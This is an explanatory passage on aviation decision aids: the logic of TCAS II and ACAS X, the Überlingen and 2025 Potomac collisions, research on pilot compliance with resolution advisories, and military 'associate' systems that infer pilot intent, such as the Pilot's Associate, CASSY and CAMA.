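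ECAM ranked and displayed the failures but could not represent the event that linked them, whereas DRAPhyS had included some paths for physical damage. The A380's pilots had to work out how the failures were linked themselves. They had unusual resources for this, since five pilots were in the cockpit because two senior captains were there to conduct checks, and the aircraft stayed controllable long enough for a lengthy review. The flight is good evidence that a crew can usefully question a procedure when there is time, but little evidence of how two pilots would manage the same list.

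### How TCAS II decides

Pilots have little time to react when another aircraft is close. TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, issues two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory helps the crew look for the other aircraft and prepare for a resolution advisory, which tells them how to manoeuvre.

According to an FAA booklet, TCAS sends radio interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to measure each aircraft's range, and the change in range to calculate the closing speed. It does not use the aircraft's navigation equipment or the controllers' ground systems, so it still works if either fails. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

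The main quantity is tau, the approximate time to the closest point of approach:

Tau in seconds = range in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots × 3,600

If two airliners are flying level at 15,000 feet, almost head-on, with a closing speed of 480 knots, tau is 45 seconds when they are 6 nautical miles apart (6 ÷ 480 × 3,600) and 30 seconds when they are 4 nautical miles apart. These are the thresholds for a traffic advisory and a resolution advisory at that altitude, so the crew has 15 seconds between the two.

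The thresholds vary with altitude:

| Altitude in feet | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Minimum range for resolution advisory | Vertical separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 s | None | None | None |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 nautical miles | 300 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 nautical miles | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 nautical miles | 350 ft |
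| 10,000–20,000 | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 nautical miles | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 nautical miles | 600 ft |

The minimum range corrects a weakness in tau. If one aircraft slowly overtakes another at 15,000 feet with a closing speed of only 30 knots, tau does not fall to 30 seconds until they are 0.25 nautical miles apart. A small turn could then cause a collision almost at once. TCAS therefore uses a modified tau that triggers the resolution advisory by 0.80 nautical miles, however slowly the aircraft are closing. The correction makes little difference in the head-on case.

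Aircraft can also pass close together on a map while safely separated in height, so TCAS applies an altitude test. At 15,000 feet, it issues a resolution advisory only if the two aircraft are within 600 feet vertically or will reach the same altitude within 30 seconds. The second condition can trigger an advisory for aircraft that are following their clearances. For example, an aircraft 1,200 feet below another and climbing at 2,400 feet a minute would reach the other's altitude in 30 seconds. TCAS may issue an advisory even if the pilot intends to level off 1,000 feet below, because it has no data on the cleared altitude. This is a nuisance alert, because the rule has worked as written but the warning is unnecessary.

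Once both tests are met, TCAS projects the other aircraft's path and compares the results of its own aircraft climbing or descending. It selects a manoeuvre that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude, provided this gives the separation in the last column of the table. It then selects the weakest instruction that achieves that separation.

The calculation assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of a g to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. In the head-on case, the aircraft takes about three seconds to reach that rate, then climbs steadily for 22 seconds before the closest approach. It gains a little under 600 feet, comfortably more than the 400-foot target. If the pilot responds ten seconds later than assumed and the other aircraft stays level, the gain is only about 340 feet.

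If both aircraft carry TCAS II, they exchange messages by data link once a second so that one goes up and the other down. Usually one system detects the threat first and transmits its choice of direction, and the other takes the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. TCAS continues to monitor the encounter and can strengthen an instruction to 2,500 feet a minute, or reverse it if the other aircraft moves the wrong way.

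The FAA tested TCAS in stages. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours in scheduled service with the displays hidden from the pilots, so engineers could examine the advice before any crew acted on it. In 1987, Piedmont pilots flew about 1,200 hours with the displays visible and were permitted to follow the advice. In its safety studies, the FAA estimated that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90% but cause some that would not otherwise have happened. TCAS depends on the other aircraft reporting its altitude accurately and not manoeuvring against the advice.

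### Why the advisory outranks the controller

The FAA tells pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control. The exceptions are when the manoeuvre would endanger the flight, or when the crew has definitely seen the aircraft that caused the advisory and can keep clear of it. A crew that does not respond becomes responsible for the separation. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from Switzerland's civil aviation office (BAZL), also requires pilots to obey at once, whatever their clearance.

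A collision over Überlingen in southern Germany made the reason plain. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet. One Zurich controller was handling them together with a late arrival at another airport. His radar was in a reduced mode without its visual conflict alert, and telephone trouble had distracted him. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute from the recorders:

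| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb"; the pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS: "descend"; the pilot begins to comply about two seconds later |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot points out the "climb" instruction; the commander answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
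| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The controller gave his instruction at least a minute too late to keep the required separation, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Climbing as TCAS instructed would also have increased the distance between the aircraft, since the Boeing was already descending. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

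Compliance is partly a matter of convention. TCAS coordinates two aircraft on the assumption that both crews will obey, and the controller has no part in that exchange. The controller at Zurich did not know about either advisory. He also told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was to their right when it was to their left. The Boeing crew died even though they followed their instructions correctly, so obedience by one crew is not enough to prevent a collision.

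The rules of the time could be read as allowing the Tupolev commander's decision. His operations manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. One ICAO procedure preserved the pilot's "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a traffic conflict. The BFU considered that freedom incompatible with TCAS. It accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but argued that the pilot has no better information than TCAS.

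The argument is strong for a night encounter like this, but it does not cover every case. The FAA keeps its exceptions because a pilot may know that an advisory would lead into terrain, or may clearly see the other aircraft by day. Even so, what a pilot sees can be misleading. The Tupolev's commander had reported the other aircraft in sight about a minute before the collision, but this did not help him judge its path. His crew had also been trained on TCAS only in the classroom, not in a simulator.

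The installed version of TCAS could reverse an advisory if an encounter changed, but only under conditions that included a vertical difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. Those conditions never arose because both aircraft were descending close together. Version 7.1, which the FAA booklet describes, added logic for encounters in which both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. It also replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the older wording by increasing their vertical speed.

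### How often pilots comply

Under the rules, pilots have almost no room to refuse a resolution advisory, but they often fail to fly it as instructed. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a study for the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) measured pilots' responses using radar recordings from busy European airspace. The recordings covered more than nine million flight hours over 12 months.

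The researchers scored each response by comparing the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory required. Their strict method followed industry guidance and applied fixed limits. Their lenient method was based on what an aircraft could have achieved if the pilot took five seconds to react and then accelerated at the rate assumed in TCAS. For instance, a fast-climbing aircraft told to "level off" may still be climbing eight seconds later even if the pilot is responding properly, and the strict method could count that as an opposite response.

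The two methods give these results eight seconds after the advisory:

| Instruction | Number | Followed, strict method | Followed, lenient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 30% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 34% |
| Level off from a descent or stay above | 353 | 42% | 65% |
| Level off from a climb or stay below | 406 | 44% | 61% |
| All | 1,029 | 38% | 55% |

*What's Going On Up There?*, also by Drozdowski and Michalski, gives the strict compliance figure of 38 percent. By that method, pilots either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction in 58 percent of cases. By the lenient method, only about 1 percent of responses were opposite, and roughly another 30 percent were weak because the pilot moved the right way but not fast enough. The lenient figure seems the fairer measure of what pilots tried to do. Still, almost half the responses did not match those on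 which TCAS had based its instructions.

Pilots in level flight did worst. By the lenient method, they correctly followed only two of 38 instructions to climb or descend, and made no marked response to 24. The head-on example at 15,000 feet is an encounter of this kind. The reason may be that starting a climb from level flight is a more noticeable departure from the plan than reducing a climb that was about to end anyway, but the radar data cannot establish this.

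Under the lenient method, airline crews followed 59 percent of advisories and business-jet crews followed 40 percent. Where the aircraft passed close to each other, correct responses to climb and descend advisories generally gave more vertical separation. Under the strict method, separation averaged 407 feet for descend advisories that crews followed and 60 feet for those where they flew the opposite way. But these averages come from four and two cases respectively, too few to reliably estimate the difference.

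The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft and used the exception that the FAA allows. Others may have responded slowly or judged the alert a nuisance. Radar tracking also lags behind a manoeuvre and measures vertical speed imperfectly. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, published by the airlines' trade association IATA, recommends that operators apply the lenient method to their own recorded flight data, which should reduce that uncertainty.

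A crew can also prevent instructions before meeting any traffic, by selecting a TCAS mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories. This mode is intended for use after an engine failure and in a few other conditions. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 that spent at least five minutes in this mode above 10,000 feet. They thought most were mistakes by crews, although some came from faulty equipment. Selecting the normal mode resembles standing consent to receive instructions, and the crews of these flights had probably withheld it unintentionally.

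In the experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68 percent of runs and, on average, for 96.6 percent of the time an advisory lasted. A brief lapse could therefore make a run count as a failure. Changes to the traffic display had no significant effect, but a training programme improved compliance. The gap between their result and the radar figures is partly due to how each study defined compliance, and pilots in an experiment are also likely to be more alert to the next advisory.

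### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

In the usual procedure, described in the FAA booklet, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the resolution advisory by hand. This is awkward because it switches the flight from automatic to manual control when little time remains. Airbus developed an alternative called AP/FD TCAS. If the autopilot is on when an advisory comes, the autopilot flies the required vertical speed. If it is off, the flight director displays guidance for the pilot to follow.

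Airbus presents the function as a response to the EUROCONTROL finding that crews fly more than 40 percent of advisories incorrectly. According to a news report on 50 Sky Shades, Airbus introduced it partly because it feared pilots would respond too slowly or in the wrong way. Airbus's companion function, TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP), reduces vertical speed earlier when an aircraft approaches its selected altitude near other traffic. This prevents some of the nuisance alerts that a fast climb towards a level-off can produce.

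With AP/FD TCAS, the crew engages the autopilot beforehand, which amounts to standing consent, instead of approving each manoeuvre. They can disconnect it if they disagree. The pilot's task changes from starting a climb within five seconds to deciding whether to stop one. If a distracted pilot does nothing, the aircraft now flies the advised manoeuvre.

This should help most with slow and weak responses, but the Georgia Tech results show that it may not help in every case. Automatic advisories increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it when the instruction was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may find that manoeuvre alarming, since it takes them towards the traffic before it takes them clear, and the autopilot cannot complete it if they switch it off halfway through. Nor can an autopilot make the other crew comply. At Überlingen, the Boeing's early response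 did not prevent the collision.

### When the ground is the threat

Warnings about terrain or windshear, a sudden change in wind that can force an aircraft down, take priority over TCAS alerts. According to the FAA booklet, the aircraft suppresses spoken TCAS alerts while either warning is active so that the crew hears one instruction at a time.

The first ground proximity warning systems relied mainly on a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground below. They compared that height with the rate of descent but gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. Modern systems also use the aircraft's position and a stored terrain map, and project the flight path forward. They typically issue a caution about a minute before predicted impact and the instruction "pull up" about 30 seconds before.

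Airlines train crews to climb at once when instructed to pull up, especially at night or in cloud, when they cannot check the warning by looking outside. A wrong position or an obstacle missing from the map can cause a false warning or prevent a warning altogether. In airliners the pilot still has to pull up, but some fighter aircraft have a system that flies the recovery automatically.

### Advice from an optimised table

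Engineers improved TCAS by adding conditions for encounters that had gone badly, such as the one at Überlingen, where both aircraft descended. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory developed its successor, ACAS X, for the FAA using a different method. Engineers specify how encounters are likely to unfold and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best instruction for each situation before the system is installed.

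A situation includes the height difference between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they come close horizontally and the advisory already in force. For each situation *s* and possible advisory *a*, the computer calculates an expected cost:

Q(*s*, *a*) = C(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min Q(*s′*, *a′*)

The first term, C, is the immediate cost. Designers assign a very large cost to a near collision, a small one to issuing an alert and another to reversing an earlier instruction. P is the probability that the encounter moves to situation *s′* in the next step, given advisory *a*. The last term is the cost of continuing from there with the best advisory available. The sum covers every possible next situation. The computer starts at the closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards.

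The results go into a large table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation from its sensors, allows for the uncertainty in that estimate, and selects the option with the lowest expected penalty. One option is to give no advisory, so the system issues one only when the expected reduction in collision risk outweighs the penalty for alerting. The probabilities can include pilots who respond late or not at all, whereas TCAS assumes a five-second response.

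The pilot still receives an instruction to climb, descend or level off, with no more explanation than TCAS gives. The change is greater for engineers, who can no longer trace a poor instruction to one written rule, as they could with the Dryden monitor. They have to examine the costs and probabilities behind a region of the table, recalculate it, and test whether the correction has made other encounters worse.

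### The 2025 Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The helicopter was above the published altitude for its route. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says that the helicopter crew, who were wearing night vision goggles, believed they had the jet in sight, and that a blocked radio transmission kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind it.

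In the midair collision over the Potomac River, the jet's TCAS worked as designed. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 19 seconds before the collision, which fits the 20-second threshold below 1,000 feet. But TCAS issues no resolution advisories below roughly 1,000 feet, and the aircraft were at about 300 feet. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* identifies this limit as the reason the crew never received an instruction that might have prevented the collision. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system.

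According to slides from the NTSB's board meeting (2026), pilots should not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone but should obey a resolution advisory immediately. The jet's crew, flying at night and late in a landing approach, therefore had a warning to look for traffic but no instruction to act on.

Designers set the altitude limit because an instruction to descend near the ground is dangerous and because aircraft around an airport routinely pass close to one another. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the FAA and the airlines rejected earlier collision avoidance systems because they would have produced too many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace, and crews would have stopped trusting them. The limit reduced unnecessary alarms by removing protection at heights where helicopters and landing aircraft share the air.

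AVweb reported that the investigators concluded that two versions of the newer system, ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xr for helicopters, could have significantly reduced the risk of this collision. They recommended moving existing and new aircraft to ACAS X and upgrading older displays to show which way nearby traffic is heading. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the airline pilots' union ALPA, supports these recommendations and also supports legislation that would require more aircraft to receive other aircraft's position broadcasts.

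Even with ACAS X, designers still have to choose the height below which an aircraft receives no instructions. A lower height would cover more encounters like the one over the Potomac, but it would also mean more instructions to crews who are seconds from landing and have little time to judge whether one of the exceptions applies.

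## Associate systems that plan and infer the pilot's intent

TCAS works without data on what the pilot plans to do next. From the mid-1980s, military laboratories in the United States, Germany, France and Britain tried to build equipment that would track the crew's plan as well as the aircraft's condition. Such an associate system is a set of cooperating aids that assesses, plans and acts somewhat like a junior crew member. Most designs relied on intent estimation, which means inferring the pilot's current task or plan from the pilot's actions.

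Experienced human crews constantly infer each other's intent. Engineers from the first associate programme told a 1994 workshop that the two people in a combat aircraft may speak only once every 10 to 15 seconds (*The Human-Electronic Crew*, edited by Taylor and Reising, 1995). Each can predict enough of the other's behaviour to act without asking. The engineers thought an electronic crew member would need a similar model of the pilot to work as well as a human one. Without that model, the pilot would have to explain every change of plan.

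### The Pilot's Associate

The first programme was the Pilot's Associate, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded and managed jointly with the Air Force. Rouse and Hummel (1987), in *The Pilot's Associate*, described it as a network of cooperating expert systems. Its second purpose was to give DARPA's research on speech recognition, parallel computers and knowledge-based software a demanding application to work towards.

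Work on building the Pilot's Associate began in 1986, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Lockheed led the air-to-air version with $13.2 million from DARPA, and McDonnell Aircraft led the air-to-ground version with $8.8 million. Both companies agreed to pay half the development costs, hoping the work would help them win the next fighter contract.

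Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza helped run the project for the Air Force. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, divided the system into five parts:

| Part | Its job |
|---|---|
| Situation assessment | Works out the state of the world outside the aircraft |
| System status | Works out the state of the aircraft's own systems |
| Tactics planner | Responds to immediate threats |
| Mission planner | Revises the briefed mission plan when events disturb it |
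| Pilot-vehicle interface | Connects the pilot with the other four parts |

In March 1988, Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulation. The software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. Given the way the designers divided the work, a stuck valve would pass through the system roughly like this:

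1. The system status part compares the valve's commanded position with the fuel readings and concludes that the valve has stuck.
2. It works out the consequence, for example that the engines can no longer draw on one tank.
3. The mission planner compares the remaining usable fuel with the briefed route and finds that the aircraft cannot complete it with a safe reserve.
4. The mission planner generates a shorter route, using the situation assessment to keep clear of known threats.
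5. The interface displays the fault and the proposed route for the pilot to consider.

SECURE, the Illinois program, analyzed only the fault and its effect on the climb. The Pilot's Associate extended the analysis to the rest of the mission, so a pilot who accepted its new route would also be accepting the diagnosis, fuel estimate and threat assessment the route was based on.

In the demonstration, the computers needed 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. This didn't alarm the managers, who had planned for faster computers to arrive around 1990. Some of the software was also not yet running on the fastest machines available.

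Conflicting advice was a harder problem. When Lockheed combined the expert systems, they sometimes gave the pilot contradictory recommendations because each had its own objective. Suppose a missile site appears after the fuel valve has stuck. A tactics planner could recommend a full-throttle turn while a mission planner recommended a fuel-saving course home. Both would be applying their rules correctly, and the pilot would have to choose between them while under attack.

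Lockheed addressed this with the plan and goal graph, which links the pilot's possible goals to plans that would serve them, and those plans to actions. When the pilot acts, the software looks for plans and goals that would explain the action, then fits its advice to them. In the missile example, a hard turn away from the site fits the goal of escaping it but not the goal of saving fuel, so the software could postpone suggesting the economical route. *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990) described a system that also tailored its responses to a pilot's flying style.

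### How the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate follows a crew

The US Army developed the idea further in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme for a two-seat attack and scout helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) explains the design and reports its main simulator trial. Miller worked on the part that managed the cockpit displays.

A helicopter crew's intent is harder to infer than a fighter crew's. A helicopter can slow down, stop or hover, so its crew has more choice about the order of tasks, and commanders are more likely to change the mission during the flight. In a paper for the 1994 workshop, Miller and his Honeywell colleague Victor Riley argued that the software should therefore track the crew's goals as well as their plans. If the software has identified that a crew wants to avoid detection, it can offer some useful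 help even when it cannot determine which route they have in mind.

The software keeps two shared stores of information. The context model holds the software's current estimate of the state of the aircraft and the world. The task network represents every task the crew can perform in the aircraft and the alternative ways of performing it. Before take-off, engineers tailor the network to the mission plan. Each task has conditions that start and end it, much like production rules. For example, if the sensors detect an unexpected enemy, the network activates a task called "actions on contact", which includes manoeuvring to avoid detection, scanning the threat and reporting it.

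However, sensors miss some threats, and those of the time could not detect small-arms fire. The crew intent estimator is meant to fill this gap by comparing the pilots' actions with stored templates of how crews carry out particular plans. If a pilot starts evasive manoeuvres, swings the weapons round and makes a radio call, the pattern matches "actions on contact", and the estimator activates that task even though no sensor has reported an enemy.

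A module called the Cockpit Information Manager then rearranges the displays to suit the active tasks. Miller illustrates this with a sequence lasting about two minutes:

| Event | Active task | Effect on the displays |
|---|---|---|
| The helicopter flies towards its area | Ingress | The map covers a wide area and shows the route |
| An unexpected threat appears | Actions on contact | The map zooms in, and threat symbols replace navigation symbols |
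| The crew decides to engage | Attack | A weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page, and a window recommends a firing position |
| The crew leaves | Egress | The wide map and navigation symbols return |

To choose a display layout, the software starts from a ranked list of the information each task requires. It estimates the workload a layout would impose and adds penalties for leaving out needed information, changing the displays too much or departing from what pilots expect. It tries other layouts while time permits and uses the one with the best score. The penalty for departing from expectations matters because an otherwise good layout is of little use if the pilot has to search for the airspeed.

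Each pilot also has four small lit buttons at the upper right of the main instrument panel. They show, in text, the mission context the software has inferred and the most important current task for the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot who sees a wrong task can press its button and enter the right one. Earlier associates gave pilots no such direct way to see and correct the inferred intent.

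The buttons let a pilot correct an assumption before it leads to more bad advice. In the bleed-valve case, SECURE gave the pilot a recommendation to accept or refuse. These buttons let the pilot correct one of the premises, but they do not show the evidence for it. The displays also change without the pilot's consent, so the pilot can correct a wrong inference only after it has taken effect.

A two-person crew also makes it less clear whose intent the associate should serve. Miller and Riley pointed out that helping one crew member might require giving instructions to the other. They wanted the software to distinguish between relaying the senior member's orders and making its own suggestions, because the junior member is free to refuse only the suggestions.

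### The 1998 simulation

Boeing ran the trial in its full-mission simulator at Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. Eight pilots, in four crews, received an average of 10.8 hours of simulator training and 13.9 hours of classroom training over two weeks. Each crew then flew 14 part-missions of 20 to 50 minutes and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, using the associate in half the missions of each type. People played the operations centre, the artillery and the other helicopters, and the crews chose their own tactics.

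Both conditions had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment, so the comparison isolates what the associate added. The crews rated their workload on a standard questionnaire called TLX, on which a higher score means more work:

| Workload measure | Without the associate | With the associate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 57 | 46 |
| Time pressure | 62 | 46 |
| Effort | 63 | 49 |
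| Physical demand | 54 | 40 |
| Frustration | 53 | 46 |

All these differences except frustration were statistically significant. Mental demand also fell significantly. On a separate five-point scale, pilots rated themselves a little over half a point more effective with the associate, but their TLX ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between conditions. Miller suggested that pilots may have judged themselves against what their equipment allowed, which would hide an improvement.

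In this trial, intent estimation worked for only one task, actions on contact. Pilots rated how often the software activated the task when it should have at an average of 4.15, on a scale where 4 means "frequently". They rated false activations, when the crew meant to continue past the threat, at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". The software had particular trouble with deliberate attacks, and the developers planned to improve how it distinguished them from chance encounters. Pilots still rated the buttons "of considerable use", though some complained of too little training on them.

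Pilots could turn off any of the automatic display behaviours before or during a flight, yet all eight left them all on throughout the full missions. Miller took this as a sign of trust and perceived benefit. It could also reflect habit, and leaving an aid on isn't strong evidence that it helps. In experiments that Miller and Riley described to the 1994 workshop, people played a computer game in which they could hand one of two tasks to automation. More than a third of the airline pilots kept using the automation throughout periods when it was failing, while students soon switched it off.

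The results are encouraging, but they come from eight people's opinions in a simulator run by one of the developers, and Miller had yet to analyse the data on crew performance. The trial also left out automatic task allocation because of budget and time limits, so the software never shifted work between the pilots and the automation within the limits that crews could approve beforehand. A false inference changed the map or replaced a page of symbols, but it could have had much worse effects if the software had also been reassigning tasks.

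### CASSY and CAMA

Reiner Onken's group at the university of the German armed forces in Munich used intent estimation mainly to catch pilots' mistakes. Its Cockpit Assistant System, CASSY, was for civil flights under instrument rules. Onken required it to direct the crew's attention to the most urgent task and, if the crew still had too much to do, to use technical means to turn the situation into one they could handle normally.

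CASSY first calculates a complete flight plan from the destination, air traffic control instructions, the weather and the aircraft's condition. A second module works out what the pilot should be doing at each point. It combines procedures from handbooks and regulations with a model of the individual pilot's habits. A third module compares these expected actions with what the aircraft is doing. If the difference exceeds a set tolerance, the software has to determine whether the pilot has made a mistake or changed the plan.

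When the aircraft turns away from its planned course, the software checks the turn against a stored set of likely intentions, such as going around a thunderstorm or abandoning an approach. If there is a storm ahead and the turn fits the pattern for avoiding it, the software revises the flight plan. If the turn matches none of the stored intentions, the software warns the pilot of a probable error.

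If the software treats a sensible turn as an error, it produces a nuisance alert, which the pilot can dismiss. Treating an error as intentional is worse, because the software would then revise the plan around the mistake and might never warn the pilot.

CASSY flew for 11 hours in June 1994 aboard ATTAS, a research aircraft of the German Aerospace Centre (DLR). The crew operated from an experimental cockpit in the cabin. They flew from Braunschweig to Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hannover, abandoned an approach at each and returned. The flights took place among normal traffic at busy airports, which the simulator could not reproduce. In their account for the 1994 workshop, Gerlach and Onken reported that:

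- CASSY worked from take-off to landing and incorporated every air traffic control instruction into its plan.
- It did this faster than existing flight management systems when controllers gave the crew headings to fly.
- It detected pilot errors, some of them deliberate, and gave suitable warnings.
- Wrong warnings were infrequent and never critical.
- Speech recognition performed about as well as in the quieter simulator, and pilots used it for complicated inputs such as radio frequencies.

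Two pilots flew with CASSY and others from Lufthansa observed. Gerlach and Onken gave no error rates, so readers cannot tell how many mistakes CASSY missed, but the flights show that the software could keep up with a real aircraft in real traffic. The Pilot's Associate had not managed this in its 1988 demonstration.

The group's next system, CAMA (Crew Assistant Military Aircraft), extended this approach to military transport missions with low-level flight, enemy missile sites and airdrops. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes how CAMA calculated a low-altitude route within seconds, using the terrain to hide the aircraft from known threats. The crew could accept, modify or reject the route. In the simulator, CAMA could also move the flight controls at the pilot's request.

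Ten German Air Force transport pilots tested CAMA in a simulator in November 1997 and May 1998. Each flew a full mission three times, with changed landing sites, crossing traffic and missile sites that appeared or moved. The pilots rated CAMA on seven-point scales and judged that it increased safety, mission efficiency and the chance of survival. They needed little training to use it.

At that stage CAMA had not flown. Onken (1999), in *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA*, announced flight tests for early 2000. The group carried them out on ATTAS that March with experienced air force transport pilots, flying instrument and low-level segments. Lenz and Onken called the tests successful but did not publish measurements alongside that assessment. The evidence that CAMA improves a mission therefore comes from the simulator tests, and chiefly from pilots' own ratings.

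### The Copilote Electronique

France's defence procurement agency started the Copilote Electronique project in 1986 for combat aircraft of around 2010. In 1994 it funded a three-year phase to demonstrate the system for the Rafale fighter in a ground simulation, which did not have to run in real time. The test missions were low-altitude strike and escort flights. The design was similar to that of the Pilot's Associate, and the French team had exchanged information with Lockheed's team.

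Five companies shared the work. SAGEM handled the aircraft's systems, Sextant Avionique the mission, Matra air threats and Dassault Electronique ground threats. Dassault Aviation was responsible for assessing the pilot and for the interface. The team recognised that dividing the work this way could produce functions that were good individually but incoherent together, much like the conflicting advisers at Lockheed. They adopted a common language for plans and goals so that every module would refer to the pilot's intentions in the same way.

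The French were unusually explicit about how advice should suit a person under pressure. Researchers in aerospace medicine drew up rules for the designers, based partly on a study of Mirage F1 reconnaissance pilots. One rule was that the system should not look for the perfect answer if the pilot would have no time to understand it. Pilots compromise between the ideal response and the mental effort it takes, and they organise their work differently according to their skills. The system also had to recognise its own limits and follow the logic pilots use to understand a situation.

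These rules imply that a simple plan can be a better recommendation than a slightly more effective one that is harder to understand. A pilot can check a simple route against what he or she already knows. If the optimal route takes a minute to understand, the pilot can only decide whether to trust it. The planned system would present only relevant information and a short list of actions, then work out the consequences of the pilot's choice before carrying it out.

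From 1988, several companies developed the Mission Management Aid with Britain's Ministry of Defence. Nine aircrew who assessed it in a simulator were concerned about how it handled defensive options and automatic weapon aiming, and about giving it responsibility for the aircraft's position and for electronic warfare. In a later project called the Cognitive Cockpit, British researchers explored how much authority to give such aids.

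### What aircrew asked for in 1994

The 1994 workshop in Cambridge, England, the third in a series, brought aircrew together with cockpit designers and artificial intelligence specialists to discuss whether people could trust the human-electronic team. In Taylor and Reising's summary, the aircrew did not object to an electronic crew member as long as it gave them no surprises and they were always in charge. They did not want to become "tag along button pushers", and they wanted designers to involve them as early as possible. They also wanted decision aids that supplied information relevant to their own criteria.

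The demand for no surprises is hard to reconcile with intent estimation, because software that infers the pilot's plan will sometimes get it wrong and make a change that surprises the pilot. This may be why predictability mattered so much to the pilots in the 1998 simulation. They rated the display manager almost always predictable, and Miller thought this helped them tolerate its occasional mistakes.

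Four engineers from Search Technology, which had worked on the Pilot's Associate, doubted that psychological models of the pilot could solve the problem, because such models depend on mental states that a computer cannot observe. The pilots they interviewed said they would more readily accept help triggered by visible features of the situation. A rule that the landing gear should be down on final approach works whether the pilot forgot it, is overloaded or has some other plan.

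Their interviews also produced general principles, including that the human can override the associate at any time and turn off all or part of it. The engineers added detail in steps so that the principles could be used in software. One principle began as "The system must never seize control from the pilot". The next version made an exception to save the pilot's life. A later version limited this exception to cases where the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot cannot recover it. The final version authorised the automation to recover the aircraft and hold it straight and level in those cases.

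This replaces a blanket prohibition with a narrow permission that pilots can read and dispute before anyone installs it. But the software still has to estimate what the pilot is able to do, which is close to estimating the pilot's mental state, as the engineers had hoped to avoid doing.

Their Hazard Monitor applied the method to simpler cases. In the United States, a crew climbing through 18,000 feet changes the altimeter from the local pressure setting to a standard one. The monitor checks for this change and can respond more strongly if the setting is still unchanged at 18,500 feet. It needs only the altitude and the setting to detect the omission, so it doesn't have to infer why it happened.

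### Why the associates did not become standard equipment

After another successful demonstration of the Pilot's Associate in November 1989, the Air Force tried to prepare the system for battle conditions, but by about 1991 it was clear that this would not work. The Good Science Project reports that the software could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft would end up after them. If a tactics planner wrongly predicts an enemy's position ten seconds ahead, it can propose a turn that puts the pilot in danger.

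Banks and Lizza wrote that implementing the programme's design had often required "nonexistent technology", including methods for reasoning with uncertain information and for modelling pilots. They also expected knowledge-based systems to be difficult to verify. They did not regard the project as a failure, because part of its purpose had been to expose such gaps.

A naval project in the same DARPA initiative had more success with similar methods. Its expert systems helped staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters plan operations, and by 1987 the systems had cut some tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. Developers tested the software beside the headquarters on the same data that the staff received. Planners could spend an hour checking a proposal, and the computer did not have to fit into a fighter. The comparison suggests that cockpit conditions caused much of the difficulty,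 beyond any weakness in rule-based planning.

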